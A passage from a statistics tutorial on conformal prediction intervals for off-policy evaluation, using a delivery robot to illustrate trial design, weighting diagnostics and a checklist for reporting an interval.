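If a group makes up 1 percent of episodes, getting 250 episodes from it takes about 25,000 in total, so the operator should deliberately include more of that group in the trial and report its coverage separately. Detecting severe failures takes far fewer episodes. The robot's bound that ignores the weather covers only 27 percent of wet-day deliveries, and a test on five wet deliveries that raises an alarm at three or more misses would detect this about 87 percent of the time.

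Some details of the trial can spoil the count:

- **Choice of episodes.** The operator should choose at random which episodes use the new policy. A trial on 250 deliveries from one dry week tests only dry-day coverage.
- **Interventions.** Suppose 15 of 250 deliveries exceed their bounds and the supervisor stops another 20 that are going badly. Coverage is 94 percent if the stopped deliveries count as successes and 86 percent if they count as misses. The cautious choice is to count them as misses.
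- **Stopping early.** The operator should stop at once if the policy causes harm. But checking the coverage after every episode and stopping at the first bad figure raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5 percent.

A trial measures the coverage of one interval from one log, while the ordinary guarantee is an average over logs. In the earlier example with 286 selected deliveries, 42 percent of valid bounds had coverage below 90 percent, and a long enough trial would reject every bound in that group. The operator should therefore decide in advance what shortfall is acceptable, or use the method of Wan and colleagues, whose guarantee applies to the particular interval being tested.

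After the trial, the operator can calibrate a new bound directly on the 250 episodes, without weights. For the robot, the new bound is the 226th smallest cost. Testing it requires fresh episodes.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite or very wide intervals | The log has few cases like those of the target policy, or the score still follows the logging policy's outcomes | Collect more data on the rare actions, choose a target policy closer to the logging policy, or fit the score to the target policy's outcomes |
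| A few cases carry most of the weight | Poor overlap, long episodes, or logging probabilities that are wrongly close to zero | Check those cases by hand, report the effective sample size, and weight by outcome or return instead of action |
| Weights do not average 1 | A wrong model of the logging policy, actions missing from the log, or chance when a few weights are very large | Refit the model, use recorded probabilities, and list the target policy's actions that the log lacks |
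| Results change with the random subsample | Too few cases survive the selection | Combine many draws, or keep every case with a weight |
| Good overall coverage with a failing group | A score that fits the group badly, in a guarantee that averages over groups | Calibrate the group separately and collect more of its cases |

Rescaling the weights removes the third symptom but not its cause. If the robot's log contained no fast deliveries, every slow delivery would have a weight of 0.3, because the log would be missing 70 percent of the target policy's actions. Dividing the weights by 0.3 would make their average 1 but leave the interval unchanged.

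### What a report of an interval should state

A reader who didn't build the interval needs the following to judge it:

1. The outcome it bounds, including the length of the episode and any discounting, and whether the range is for one episode or an average.
2. The target policy, the logging policy and the dates of the log.
3. The source of the logging probabilities, either recorded or fitted, and any other model in the weights.
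4. The nominal coverage, and whether it holds on average over logs or with a stated confidence for this log.
5. The number of cases used for fitting, calibration and testing, with the number that survived any selection.
6. The effective sample size, the largest weight, the average weight before rescaling, and any cap.
7. The median length of the intervals and the share that are infinite, since an infinite interval always covers.
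8. The result of each test, with its number of episodes and an explanation of how the outcomes under the target policy were obtained.
9. Coverage and case counts for each group that matters.
10. The number of random draws, the rule for combining them, and how much the interval changes with a new set of draws.
11. The unrecorded causes that could plausibly affect both actions and outcomes, with a sensitivity analysis if there is one.
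12. The changes that would make the interval out of date, such as an update to the policy.
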